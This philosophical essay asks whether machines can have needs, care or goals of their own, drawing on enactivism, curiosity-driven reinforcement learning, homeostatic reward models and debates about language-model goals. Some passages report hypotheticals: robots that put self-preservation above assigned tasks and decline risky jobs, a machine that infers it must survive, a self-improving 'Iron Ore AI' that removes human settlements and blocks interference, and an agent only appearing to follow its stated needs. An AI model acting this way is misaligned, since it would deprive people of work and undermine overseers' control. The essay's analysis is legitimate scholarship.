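How open the cell should be depends on what is outside it and what it already has, so it must keep regulating what passes through its membrane. To do this well, it must detect its own condition and that of its surroundings, and act on what it detects. Enactivists consider this enough to make the cell a rudimentary agent.

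The cell's existence is also precarious. A stone can last a million years without doing anything, but a cell's parts keep breaking down, and the cell soon falls apart if it stops replacing them. So things are good or bad for the cell depending on whether they help it continue. Sugar may be good for it and acid bad, although nobody has assigned a value to either. Acid also dissolves limestone, but the limestone does nothing to stay in existence, so we have less reason to say the acid is bad for it. On the enactive account, human thought grows out of larger versions of the same self-maintaining pattern.

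Di Paolo says that when the parts of a body depend on one another and on the outside world, and nothing is guaranteed, "there's investment in getting things right". He concludes that such a body "intrinsically cares". If caring means having something at stake, even a cell plausibly cares, though it presumably feels nothing. Saying that the cell minds what happens to it would be a further claim. So enactivists, unlike Boden, can explain caring without first explaining feeling.

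Ball's *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious* reports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument that living systems have "skin in the game" because they actively maintain themselves, and that it may be impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is. Seth thinks we should hesitate to assume that language models will become conscious once they are big enough, but he doesn't claim that only living matter could ever be conscious.

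Language models fall well short of the enactive standard. A model would meet it only if its output maintained the model itself, so that saying the wrong words would threaten its existence. The essayist in Quanta Magazine writes of a language model that "what it says has no bearing on what it is." That is slightly too strong, since a company may retrain or withdraw a model whose answers annoy its customers. But in that case the company does the regulating. Similarly, a novel may go out of print after bad reviews without having a stake in them.

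An agent could come closer if it had to earn money online to rent the computers it ran on, since its work would then help to keep it running. But if it ran out of money and stopped, the file containing its numbers wouldn't decay and anyone with a copy could start it again, so it would have much less to lose than a starving animal.

Some enactivists would say that a system can't have goals of its own without self-production. Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems can set their own intrinsic goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm gets its target from outside. Self-production helps explain why continuing to exist is the cell's own goal, since the cell itself benefits. It is less clear how self-production explains most human goals. A stamp collector, for example, doesn't need stamps to stay alive and may skip lunch to buy one.

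Even if Jaeger is right about whose goals AlphaZero pursues, the enactive argument supports only the conclusion that AlphaZero has nothing at stake in a game of chess, which is no reason to expect it to stop trying to win.

### Whether need requires life

Boden was writing about what separates living things from machines long before her Aeon essay. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), she asks whether something must metabolise to be alive, and concludes that the answer depends on how strictly we define "metabolise".

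If metabolism means only depending on energy to exist, then creatures in a computer simulation metabolise, because they vanish when somebody switches off the computer. We might instead require each individual to have its own supply of energy, which it spends on its behaviour. Grey Walter's robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, met this standard in the mid-twentieth century. They moved around the floor on battery power and stopped every so often to recharge.

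In the more demanding sense that biologists use, a living thing also uses matter and energy to build and maintain its own body. The tortoises did not do this, and Boden concluded that no robot envisaged so far would be alive by this standard.

This also helps with a dispute among Hankins's readers about the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low. One reader called this exactly analogous to hunger. Another replied that a Roomba is only a clever arrangement of switches and no more wants to recharge than a lamp wants to give light. We can say what the Roomba lacks without deciding whether a machine made of switches could ever want anything. A Roomba that fails to reach its dock is undamaged and works again once somebody carries it there and it recharges, whereas an animal that fails to find food starts to break down its own tissues and eventually dies.

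Boden suggested in 1998 that people might one day make things with an exotic biochemistry, perhaps not even based on carbon, and that these might well be alive. Maturana and Varela also allowed that people could make a living system. If an artefact could be alive, it could presumably have needs, so Boden went too far in 2018 when she said that we can't sensibly ascribe needs to artefacts. The better objection to ascribing needs to present computers is that they do little or nothing to keep themselves in existence.

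Taylor would concede even more to machines. He argues that an AI would unavoidably have needs much like those at the bottom of Maslow's hierarchy, whether or not it wanted them met. A data centre does need electricity and cooling, but a car needs oil in the same way, and we would normally say that the driver is the one who needs the car to run. A system has needs of its own only if things can go well or badly for it. Enactivists think that self-maintenance makes this possible.

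Yet things that aren't organisms can maintain themselves too. Boden points out that the general idea of autopoiesis also applies to businesses and societies. A company replaces staff who leave, repairs its buildings, and goes bankrupt if it does these things badly for long enough. If caring requires only self-maintenance, then the company itself, not just its staff, cares about its sales, which most of us would find odd. Maturana and Varela would say a company isn't alive, because they require autopoiesis in physical space. But Di Paolo would then need to explain why a body can care when an organisation can't.

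Computer simulations raise a similar problem. In 1977 Milan Zeleny published a model of a cell, based on about twenty rules. A catalyst turns simulated raw material into links, and the links join into chains until one of them closes around the catalyst. This membrane lets raw material in but keeps the catalyst and any loose links inside. When part of the membrane disintegrates, links can bond again and close the gap. Neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela considered the model alive.

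Less does seem to be at stake in Zeleny's model than in a cell. The simulated membrane breaks only because a rule makes its links disintegrate sometimes, and a programmer could delete that rule, whereas nobody can exempt a cell from the second law of thermodynamics. But as long as the rule stays in place, the membrane will last only if the model keeps repairing it, and it's hard to say why the possibility of deleting the rule should matter so much.

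*Machine wanting* suggests that human wanting probably depends on a mechanism contained within some kind of neural field. In principle the containment could be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants. But there are reasons to think that physical containment works better and may require new hardware. According to Ball, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell responded to Seth that brains and silicon chips differ in countless details, and we don't know which of them matter.

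### Machines with needs

If caring depends on a certain kind of organisation, engineers could try to build it. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed this in their 2019 article "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines". Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as temperature, within the range an organism can survive. Man and Damasio suggested making robots out of soft materials, which are easier to damage than steel, and filling them with sensors. The robot would act to keep its own condition within a safe range. It would also learn to connect what it saw and heard with what happened to its body, so it could judge a hot stove, for example, by what the stove might do to it.

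Man and Damasio hoped that this would lead to something like feeling, and that a robot with something to lose would also behave more intelligently. They were proposing a line of research, not reporting on a finished robot. (Engineers can do something simpler in software, by rewarding a program for keeping an internal number such as its battery level within a certain range.)

A machine doesn't gain a stake in its future just because it will eventually stop. The Next Web's *Codifying humanity* (2021) proposes giving every neural network a "digital time-bomb" that will go off at a random, undisclosed time, in the hope that a network aware of its mortality would set objectives for itself. But nothing the network did would change when the bomb went off, whereas what a cell does now affects whether it will still exist in an hour.

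Di Paolo has imagined a robot that is more like the cell in this respect. It can learn skills, but they weaken when it doesn't use them, and using them can make it overheat. If it rests for too long, it will lose the skills it needs to restore its energy, but if it practises for too long, it may damage itself. No fixed schedule will be right in all circumstances, so the robot must keep adjusting, just as the cell keeps regulating its membrane. Di Paolo calls a machine with this kind of organisation a "free artifact" and says that it is "not inconceivable".

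Di Paolo doubts that a robot that really cared would be very useful to us, because it would care more fundamentally about existing than about completing our goals. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, expects a machine to work out that it must survive in order to complete them. Di Paolo suggests that if we asked the robot to do a job when it was close to overheating, it might answer, "Isn't it better if I do it tomorrow?" When he taught autonomous systems at the University of Sussex, he used to warn his students that they probably couldn't send an autonomous robot to Mars, because it would think the trip too risky and tell them to go instead. The Quanta essayist adds that a free artifact would have its own moods and interests, and would not happily work for us 24 hours a day.

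Such a machine would probably be less obliging than a chatbot. But living things don't always put their own existence first. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and parents have run into burning houses to save their children. Evolution has produced creatures that have a stake in surviving but will still give up their lives for something else, so perhaps engineers could build machines like that. One of Hankins's readers thought a minesweeping robot should value finding a mine far above preserving itself.

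Having something to lose can also make a worker more useful. A climber who is afraid of falling, for example, checks her knots. A robot that looks after itself may even be well suited to Mars, where there is no mechanic to repair it, though Di Paolo could still be right that it wouldn't volunteer to go. In a system that answers questions from a data centre, where technicians replace whatever breaks, caring would probably cause more problems than it solved.

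If so, companies have little reason to build chatbots that care. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini worries that something like biological agency could emerge in digital systems anyway, and considers this a more plausible and nearer threat than a runaway superintelligence. He thinks it wouldn't require high intelligence. Tom Ray, a tropical botanist, set a small precedent when he filled a virtual world called Tierra with short programs that copied themselves and competed for computer memory. Some of their descendants lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. These parasites were shorter, so more of them could fit into the same memory, and they did well.

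## How goals and curiosity are built into machines

Engineers who want a machine to pursue a goal usually choose a reward and use reinforcement learning to find behaviour that earns it, whereas nobody gave Tierra's parasites a goal.

A system that learned only from its next reward would be of little use, because most things worth doing begin with steps that earn nothing. So the algorithm tries to maximise the *return*, a sum of all the rewards to come in which later ones count for less:

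return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

Suppose a robot can pick up a coin worth 1, which ends the game. It can instead pick up a key, which earns nothing, and use the next step to open a chest worth 3. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the coin has a return of 1 and the key has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so training favours the key. If the designers lower γ to 0.2, the key's return falls to 0.6 and the robot learns to take the coin immediately rather than wait for the larger reward.

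The robot has to discover this by trial and error. Once it has opened the chest, the algorithm raises its estimate of the reward to expect when the robot is holding the key. The next time the robot picks up the key, that higher estimate leads the algorithm to raise its estimate for picking up the key too. In a longer game, the estimate for the corridor that leads to the key rises in the same way. The robot ends up fetching keys although nobody rewarded it for doing so, much as if it had formed an instrumental goal.

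### Curiosity as a bonus

A system with a clearly defined goal may still never start learning, because it must first earn a reward at least once. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Until then, every action earns zero, so the algorithm has nothing to strengthen.

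One remedy is to pay the system for exploring. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the usual formula:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β (beta) sets how much exploring counts relative to the task. The system computes the intrinsic reward internally. In the simplest kind of artificial curiosity, the system predicts what it will observe next, and its intrinsic reward is the size of its error. If β is 0.1 and the error on entering an unfamiliar room is 40, the robot receives a bonus of 4 for going in, even if the room contains nothing it needs. As the robot comes to know the room, its predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so it can get more reward by going somewhere else.

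Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) revived interest in this idea with *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. They saw that a system trying to predict every pixel would stay curious forever about leaves moving in a breeze, which are hard to predict and don't affect it. So they trained one network to work out, from two successive views, which action the agent had taken between them. Leaves don't help with that task, so the training doesn't push the network to represent them. A second network predicted the first network's representation of the next view, and the agent's bonus was the error in that prediction.

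Pathak and colleagues tested the design in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where the agent earned 1 for finding a vest and nothing for anything else. When the vest was 270 steps away by the best route, an agent without curiosity never learned to find it, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. At 350 steps, the agent without curiosity still failed and the curious one succeeded in 66% of runs, though there seem to have been only three runs. When they replaced the curiosity signal with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so the benefit came from the predictions and not merely from a more varied reward.

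They then removed the task reward and trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Their explanation is that an agent that gets killed sees only a small part of the game and soon runs out of things to be curious about. The agent stopped at a pit 38% of the way through the level, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. It never got across, so it had no sign that the level continued on the other side.

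Results on the third level bear on whether such an agent is still curious once training ends. When Pathak and colleagues froze the agent after training it on the first level, it covered an average distance of 319 on the third. When they let it continue training there, with curiosity as its only reward, the distance fell to 97. The agent could predict everything up to a hard point that it could not get past, so it received almost no reward and its behaviour slowly deteriorated. The researchers compare this to boredom. This could not happen to the frozen agent, because the reward was no longer changing its network, but it still explored as it had learned to.

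### The noisy television

Curiosity of this kind has a well-known weakness, which is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine a television showing static on a screen of 100 pixels, each of which is black (0) or white (1) at random at every moment. A predictor can do no better than guess 0.5 for each pixel. Its squared error is then 0.25 per pixel, or 25 for the whole screen, however long it watches. Compare an unfamiliar room where the error starts at 40 and halves with each visit:

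| Visit | Error in the room | Error at the television | Fall in error, room | Fall in error, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | – | – |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for its prediction error gets about 80 from ten visits to the room and 250 from ten looks at the television. Once the error in every room within easy reach has fallen below 25, it gets the most reward by watching the static indefinitely. If it is instead rewarded for reducing its error, it gets nothing from the television, where its error doesn't fall, but still gets a reward from visiting the room as long as there is something left to learn there.

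According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber used prediction errors as rewards in 1991, soon ran into problems with noise, and proposed rewarding the fall in error over time, which is called learning progress. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer took the same approach in 2007. This approach also seems closer to what people do, since Hou and colleagues cite evidence that people track their own learning progress when they explore.

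For a long time, improvement in prediction was hard to measure. Static never repeats, so a system can't look at the same screen twice to see whether its predictions have improved. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of Schmidhuber's solution but thought nobody had a computationally feasible way to carry it out. Hou and colleagues use a second network, which learns how wrong the previous version of the predictor tended to be in a given situation. The reward is that expected error minus the current error (strictly, they compare logarithms of the errors). For static, the two errors are about the same, so the reward is close to zero.

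They tested this in a simulation of a car on a hill, adding an action that froze the car and showed the agent random observations instead. Their agent visited 77% of the possible combinations of position and speed without the noise and 67% with it. For an agent using Pathak's kind of curiosity, coverage fell from 91% to 13% when the noise was added. So seeking learning progress led to less exploration than seeking prediction error when everything was predictable, but to much more when some observations were random.

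Pathak's design did badly on the hill even though it was meant to ignore things like static and had passed a test of this. Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise, and the agent still found the vest every time. But that noise had nothing to do with the agent's actions, whereas the extra action on the hill caused the random observations. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) had already identified this weakness in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, where they put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that worked as its remote control. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) says that the agent stopped moving about and "learns to switch channels forever".

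A measure of progress also has to handle subjects that are difficult but learnable, since these too produce large errors at first. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) tests a new measure on a learner that only chooses which group of images to study. In the hardest group, each label covers four very different-looking kinds of image, so the learner more or less has to memorise them. A good measure should eventually lead the learner to study this group, but never to study images that are pure noise.

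### Curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge

Another way around the television problem is to have the system predict something that is never random. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues start with a network whose internal numbers are set at random and then never changed. It turns each screen of the game into a list of arbitrary outputs. A second network learns to predict those outputs, and its error is the bonus. The error is larger for unfamiliar screens. Because the first network always gives the same outputs for the same screen, there is always a right answer to learn.

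With this bonus, an agent averaged 8,152 points at Montezuma's Revenge. The same learning algorithm without a bonus averaged 2,497, and the average human player scores 4,753. As far as Burda and colleagues knew, no earlier program had beaten the average human without watching demonstrations or reading the game's internal state. But most of their runs took nearly two billion frames, about a year of continuous play.

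For comparison, they gave an otherwise identical agent a bonus for failing to predict the *next* screen, and it averaged 400. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game was set to repeat the agent's previous action at random times, so an agent standing in a doorway couldn't tell which room it would be in a moment later. This unpredictability kept earning the agent a bonus, just as a television would have.

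Once the more successful agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped in and out between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest it did so because dangerous situations are hard to get into and so remained rare in its experience.

In the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, curiosity made agents more careful. The researchers ran agents driven only by curiosity in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, with no score to learn from and no signal that a game had ended. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, though in a few games curious agents did worse than random. The agents generally avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. For such an agent, death is "just another transition", to avoid "only if it is boring". The same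 reward for reaching unfamiliar situations can therefore make an agent look cautious in one game and reckless in another, but the agent has no stake in staying alive in either case.

These agents did well partly because people design games to be interesting, with new things to see for players who make progress. They were also poor at planning. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get through two locked doors at the end. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the player must leave two easier doors shut to save keys for the last two. The agent earned points for opening the easier doors and too small a bonus for leaving them shut, so it rarely found the right strategy. Later methods learn faster, though they may not plan any better. Hou and colleagues' agent needed about 20 million steps to reach scores that took the rival methods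 at least 40 million.

### Systems that choose their own goals

Curious agents look for whatever is new to them, but engineers have also built agents that choose what to practise, as a person learning the piano usually does. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes the Teacher-Student method, in which an agent picks its next task from a list according to how fast it has been improving at each one. It estimates this rate by fitting a straight line to its recent rewards and taking the slope.

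Suppose the machine's success rate has stayed at 95% on the first task and 2% on the second, but has risen from 30% to 45% on the third. It will practise the third task because it is improving there. Once it stops improving, it may find that it can now learn the second task, and move on to that. No one has to tell it when to switch, and its designers may not know in advance what order it will practise the tasks in.

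It is unclear whether this goal is the agent's own, because the agent chose to practise the third task but the designers wrote the list and the rule for choosing from it. The survey also describes methods that train two networks against each other instead of using a list of separate tasks. These methods leave more of the choice to the system, but people still decide what makes a goal worth choosing.

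Agents built on language models can describe any goal that a person can, but Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that they have no intrinsic motivation and work only on external inputs. The paper also mentions newer agents that can analyse and modify themselves, and so learn how to improve. These agents don't choose what counts as an improvement, and they need a way of testing whether each change has helped, which limits them to tasks where success is easy to check.

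### Needs as set points

Curiosity gives a system a reason to keep exploring until it runs out of new things, whereas hunger can be satisfied by a meal. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) shows how to build needs like hunger into the reward.

Their model gives each internal variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, a set point. The *drive* is the distance between the animal's current state and the set point, and the reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive. If a single variable has a set point of 10, going from 6 to 8 reduces the distance from 4 to 2, so the reward is 2. Going from 9 to 11 gives no reward, because the distance is 1 before and after. Going from 10 to 12 gives a reward of −2, a punishment for behavior such as overeating.

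In the full model, the drive can grow faster than the distance. If the drive is the square of the distance, going from 6 to 8 gives a reward of 16 − 4 = 12, while going from 8 to 10 gives only 4, so the same mouthful is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. When there are several needs, Keramati and Gutkin raise each distance to a power, add the results and take a root of the sum. With fourth powers and a square root, an animal that is 2 short of food and not thirsty gets a reward of 4 from eating its fill. If it is also 4 short of water, the same meal gives a reward of only about 0.5, because thirst now accounts for nearly all of the drive.

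Keramati and Gutkin's model answers Neisser's complaint that programs had only one motive. It maximises a single quantity, but several needs compete to control its behaviour, and the state of its body determines which one prevails. Simon had imagined hunger as a level that interrupts other activities when it crosses a threshold, whereas in this model hunger changes the value of everything else.

Keramati and Gutkin also give a reason for discounting future rewards. Suppose an animal at 6 moves to 8 and then to its set point of 10. If reward is again the plain reduction in distance from the set point, it gets 2 and then 2. If it first starves itself down to 2 and then eats its way back to 10, it gets −4 and then 8. Both routes add up to 4, so without discounting the animal would have no reason to avoid nearly starving. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the direct route is worth 2 + 1.8 = 3.8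 and the starvation route −4 + 7.2 = 3.2. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, with discounting, the behaviour that maximises reward also keeps the body closest to its set points.

The model can also learn to act before a need arises. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave animals a signal and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents running on the model learned to do the same, simply because the response kept them nearer to their set point.

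Keramati and Gutkin meant this as a theory of animals, but the reward also works in artificial agents. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses it with larger neural networks. This does not mean that such an agent needs anything, because the program normally keeps running however far a simulated temperature drifts from its set point.

Even an animal's reward can fail to match its needs. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses the taste and smell of food to estimate how much good it will do, without waiting for digestion. That would explain why thirsty animals in one experiment would not work for water that went straight into their stomachs, and why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. A machine whose sensors overestimated its battery charge would make the same kind of mistake.

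### Needs for a conversation

A chatbot has no body, so a designer who wants to give it needs can't use bodily ones such as keeping blood sugar stable. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, June 2026) proposes needs that suit a conversation. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most things people can.) The agent would track how competent and how uncertain it is, whether it is on good terms with the user, whether it is staying within legitimate bounds, whether the user needs care, and a few other things. It should keep each of these within an acceptable range instead of maximising it, so that it doesn't, for example, try to nurture people for ever.

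The agent goes through ten stages in each turn of the conversation. It reads the situation and estimates how far each need is from its target, which gives a set of urges. It uses these urges to choose six settings for how to think, such as how fast, how carefully, and how readily to switch goals. It labels this state with a word like "concern" or "curiosity", and only then interprets what the user has said. Next it lists possible actions, scores them, carries one out, and learns by comparing the result with what it expected. Finally, it updates its overall state gradually, so that one strange message can't transform its personality.

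The scoring discourages the agent from doing well on one consideration by doing badly on another. For each goal, it multiplies the scores for the considerations in favour of an action and takes a root, instead of adding them up. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for accuracy gets 0.3, although its ordinary average is 0.5, so it loses to an answer that scores 0.4 on both. A strong enough objection reduces an action's score for that goal to zero.

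If a student arrives distressed for a meditation session, the agent's need to care for the user rises sharply, and it chooses to empathise and then guide the student's breathing. If a researcher asks the same kind of agent to summarise the literature on sleep and memory, its need to reduce uncertainty rises instead, so it asks what the researcher wants to know. It can also choose to say nothing when silence serves its needs best.

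Mikeda and Goertzel think earlier language-model agents lack this kind of structure. They discuss Generative Agents (2023), in which simulated characters remember what has happened to them, reflect on it and make plans. Any apparent goals come from the model's interpretation of its own memories, with no lasting state of need behind them. Desire-Driven Autonomy (2025) gives a model desires instead of a task, but supplies them as text in a prompt. Inner Thoughts (2025) lets an agent keep thinking while others talk, so that it can join in without being asked, but reduces its motivation to a single number.

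The criticism is a fair description, but it is less clear how much it matters. If an agent stores its need for competence as a number, and the number ends up in a prompt, the language model still receives some text. A stored number is easier to inspect, and it won't disappear when the conversation gets too long. To find out whether it also makes the agent more persistent or consistent, somebody would have to build both kinds of agent and compare them. Mikeda and Goertzel say theirs is not a complete implemented system, and they report no experiments. They also worry that a system might learn to appear to follow its stated needs while pursuing something else.

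### Whether the motivation is borrowed

One objection to all of these designs is that the motivation belongs to the people who wrote them. They chose γ and β, decided to give a bonus for prediction errors, and put the set point at 10. Franceschelli and Musolesi call curiosity in reinforcement learning an "approximate, synthetic version" of intrinsic motivation. Psychologists who study creativity understand real intrinsic motivation as an interest in the task itself, which may even involve choosing a different task or changing the current one to make it more enjoyable.

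They are right that an agent with a curiosity bonus can't decide to find something else interesting. The formula is fixed, and an engineer can remove the reward for exploring by setting β to zero. But a child doesn't choose to be curious either, and we have seen that a goal can be one's own even if it came from elsewhere.

The objection also treats writing a bonus as if it were the same as specifying what the agent will do to earn it. Pathak and colleagues wrote a formula about prediction errors, and the agent learned to kill Mario's enemies. The formula was borrowed, but the particular things the agents went after were mostly not in it. The designs differ a good deal in how much they leave to the system:

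| Design | Keeps going without a task from a user | Settled by the system, not its designers | Something at stake for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted task reward | Only towards what the designers score | The steps on the way | No |
| Prediction-error bonus | Until everything is predictable, or for ever if something is random | What to explore | No |
| Learning progress | While it can still learn | What to explore, and when to move on | No |
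| Choosing from a list of tasks | While practice helps | Which task to practise | No |
| Set points | Whenever a variable is off its set point | How to restore it | Only if its existence depends on the variable |
| Conversational needs (proposed) | In principle | How to meet the needs | No |

None of these designs requires the system to feel anything. Mikeda and Goertzel's agent would have states labelled "feelings", but they use the word for a summary of its needs and settings, and describe their concern as architectural, not metaphysical. Someone who says that machines lack motivation because they feel nothing can therefore accept every result here. It is much harder to argue that a machine needs a person to set each task to keep it busy, because agents driven only by curiosity kept themselves busy in dozens of games.

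Franceschelli and Musolesi don't want agents to have a genuine interest in their work. They point out that such an agent might enjoy tasks that are useless to us, and might even escape human control. But an agent with only a synthetic bonus can also spend time on useless tasks, as the one in Montezuma's Revenge did by jumping over a skull.

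## Whether training gives language models goals of their own

Unlike the curious agents, whose rewards were defined by a written formula, a language model has no such formula for its interests. Developers train it first to predict text and then to be useful, and people disagree about whether this gives it any goals beyond those in its prompt.

### Predicting the next word

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that language models have no goals. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that anything without one is "just a behaving system". Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because it "doesn't change the world". In his view, predicting the tokens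 has no influence on which ones come.

He is right about the first stage of training. Suppose a recipe in the training text says to bake something for forty minutes. Whether the model gave "forty" a probability of 0.9 or 0.001, the next word is still "forty", and training changes the model to fit the text. The model's predictions therefore have the direction of fit of a belief, not a desire.

Sutton also argues that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to do. Winning or losing shows whether a chess program's moves were good. A language model gets no such feedback on its responses to a user, because nothing in its set-up defines what a right response would be. He also thinks the user's reply can't surprise the model in any meaningful sense, since the model won't change as a result.

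Patel objected that models do adjust while they work. A model solving a maths problem may write that its approach is wrong and try another. Sutton wants changes that last, and a network's weights normally stay the same after training. But a goal doesn't have to last beyond the task. A carpenter who forgot everything overnight could still want to finish the table he was working on.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later argued that learning to predict text is itself reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Each episode lasts one token, and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token. Even if this is a fair description, it doesn't give the model much of a goal, because there are no later rewards to prepare for. The robot that could choose between a coin and a key learned to fetch the key only because training counted a reward that came later.

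But developers also use much longer episodes. Patel pointed out to Sutton that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it seemed to have the goal of getting maths problems right. In this kind of training, a model might make ten attempts at a problem, each thousands of tokens long. If an automatic check finds the right answer in two of them, the algorithm makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in those two. The model may have used algebra in one, and in the other tried geometry, found a mistake and started again. The reward depends on the answer, so training favours whatever steps lead to it, whether or not a person would have written them.

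Sutton conceded that in maths the models "can have a goal to find the proof", and that they are in some way given that goal. He thinks maths is a special case because it is mostly computation, whereas a system has to learn from experience what its actions do in the physical world. Programming seems to lie in between, since a program runs or crashes whatever the model predicted. Sutton's doubt is about how much these systems can learn, which is compatible with his concession that they can have a goal.

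Sutton also can't easily object that the goal came from someone else, because he told Patel that the reward in reinforcement learning is arbitrary, and might be winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel. He likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that these goals needn't be the agent's own, since we can easily imagine an intelligent servant.

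Predicting text is not a goal, but a system that began by predicting text may have acquired goals from later training. Even so, it might have only the goals that people give it.

### Whether narrow desires can grow

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg argue that a machine with narrow desires can't acquire broad ones just by becoming more intelligent. They are replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that purposive behaviour might "emerge spontaneously" from powerful search processes. Their argument has five premises:

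- An agent needs desires as well as beliefs in order to act.
- The world can correct an agent's beliefs, but not its desires.
- An agent can therefore get a new desire only from one it already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
- A desire can't produce another that is more productive than itself, meaning one that can direct behaviour in a wider variety of situations.
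- A general agent, which can act in many different situations, needs productive desires.

If these are all true, a specialised machine can't turn itself into a general agent.

Someone can look out of the window and find that she is wrong to believe it is raining, but not that she is wrong to want rain. Jebari and Lundborg think she will come to want rain only if she already wants something connected with it, such as a good crop of tomatoes.

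Similarly, AlphaZero wants to get its pieces into a winning position, so it may come to want to move a pawn from d2 to d3. The desire to move the pawn could not have produced the desire to win. However good AlphaZero gets at chess, it will never start wanting to make paperclips. But a machine that wanted paperclips could come to want to win at chess if it thought beating AlphaZero would get it more of them.

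The premise that desires only produce narrower ones is hard to dispute, partly because of how Jebari and Lundborg define productivity. Suppose a man wants only to win a chess prize. He needs a coach, so he comes to want money to hire one. Wanting money looks broader than wanting the prize. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that the desire for the prize must have been just as broad, since it produced the desire for money. But then we can't tell how broad a desire is only from what its holder has done so far. We would also have to know what the holder would do with much more knowledge.

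Their own example of Iron Ore AI has the same difficulty. This imaginary machine wants to produce pig iron from iron ore, but it is ignorant and not very clever, so its makers think it is specialised. It realises that it would produce more iron if it were more intelligent, and improves itself. Still acting on its original desire, it then learns that there is a lot of ore under human settlements, decides to remove the settlements, and plans to stop people from interfering.

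Jebari and Lundborg compare the machine to a dog, a general agent limited only by its low intelligence. They think nobody is likely to build Iron Ore AI by mistake, though they don't argue for this at length. A commenter on *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* objects that their argument becomes circular if we can identify the dangerous machines only by trying them out.

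Jebari and Lundborg's reason for thinking that existing machines are different is that we usually describe their desires too generously. These machines tend to have much more specific instructions than such descriptions suggest, so we shouldn't expect a robot lawnmower to notice that sticks get in its way and infer that it should remove the tree they fall from. A Roomba doesn't want a clean floor, since it only moves about at random and changes direction when it bumps into something.

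Jebari and Lundborg say the same about a game that the physicist Max Tegmark describes, in which a computer earns points when its character saves sheep. A wolf can kill the character, and Tegmark says the computer learns to want to preserve its life. They reply that it has merely learned which sequence of left, right, up and down moves gets the highest score, and would not avoid other predators. Whether it avoids other predators is a good test, and a machine could pass it. If the character also kept away from lions it had never seen, Jebari and Lundborg would need another explanation.

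A more serious problem is where a machine's first desire comes from. The reply to Jebari and Lundborg points out that an AI has no desires about the game StarCraft before training but wants to win at it afterwards, because an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's numbers) has changed it. Jebari and Lundborg can call the optimiser an outside influence, but if we count the network and the optimiser as one system, that system has acquired a new desire by itself. Whether desires can arise from within therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary, and where we draw it doesn't affect what the machine will do.

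Their argument mostly doesn't apply to language models anyway, because it is about machines that start with narrow desires and broaden them without help. A language model's training covers a huge range of subjects from the start, and developers then train it to help with tasks as varied as debugging code and writing letters of complaint. If this gives the model a desire to do what the user asks, that desire is extremely productive. Combined with the belief that the user wants to go to Turin, it produces a desire to find a timetable, and if the user wants a sonnet, it produces a desire to find a rhyme.

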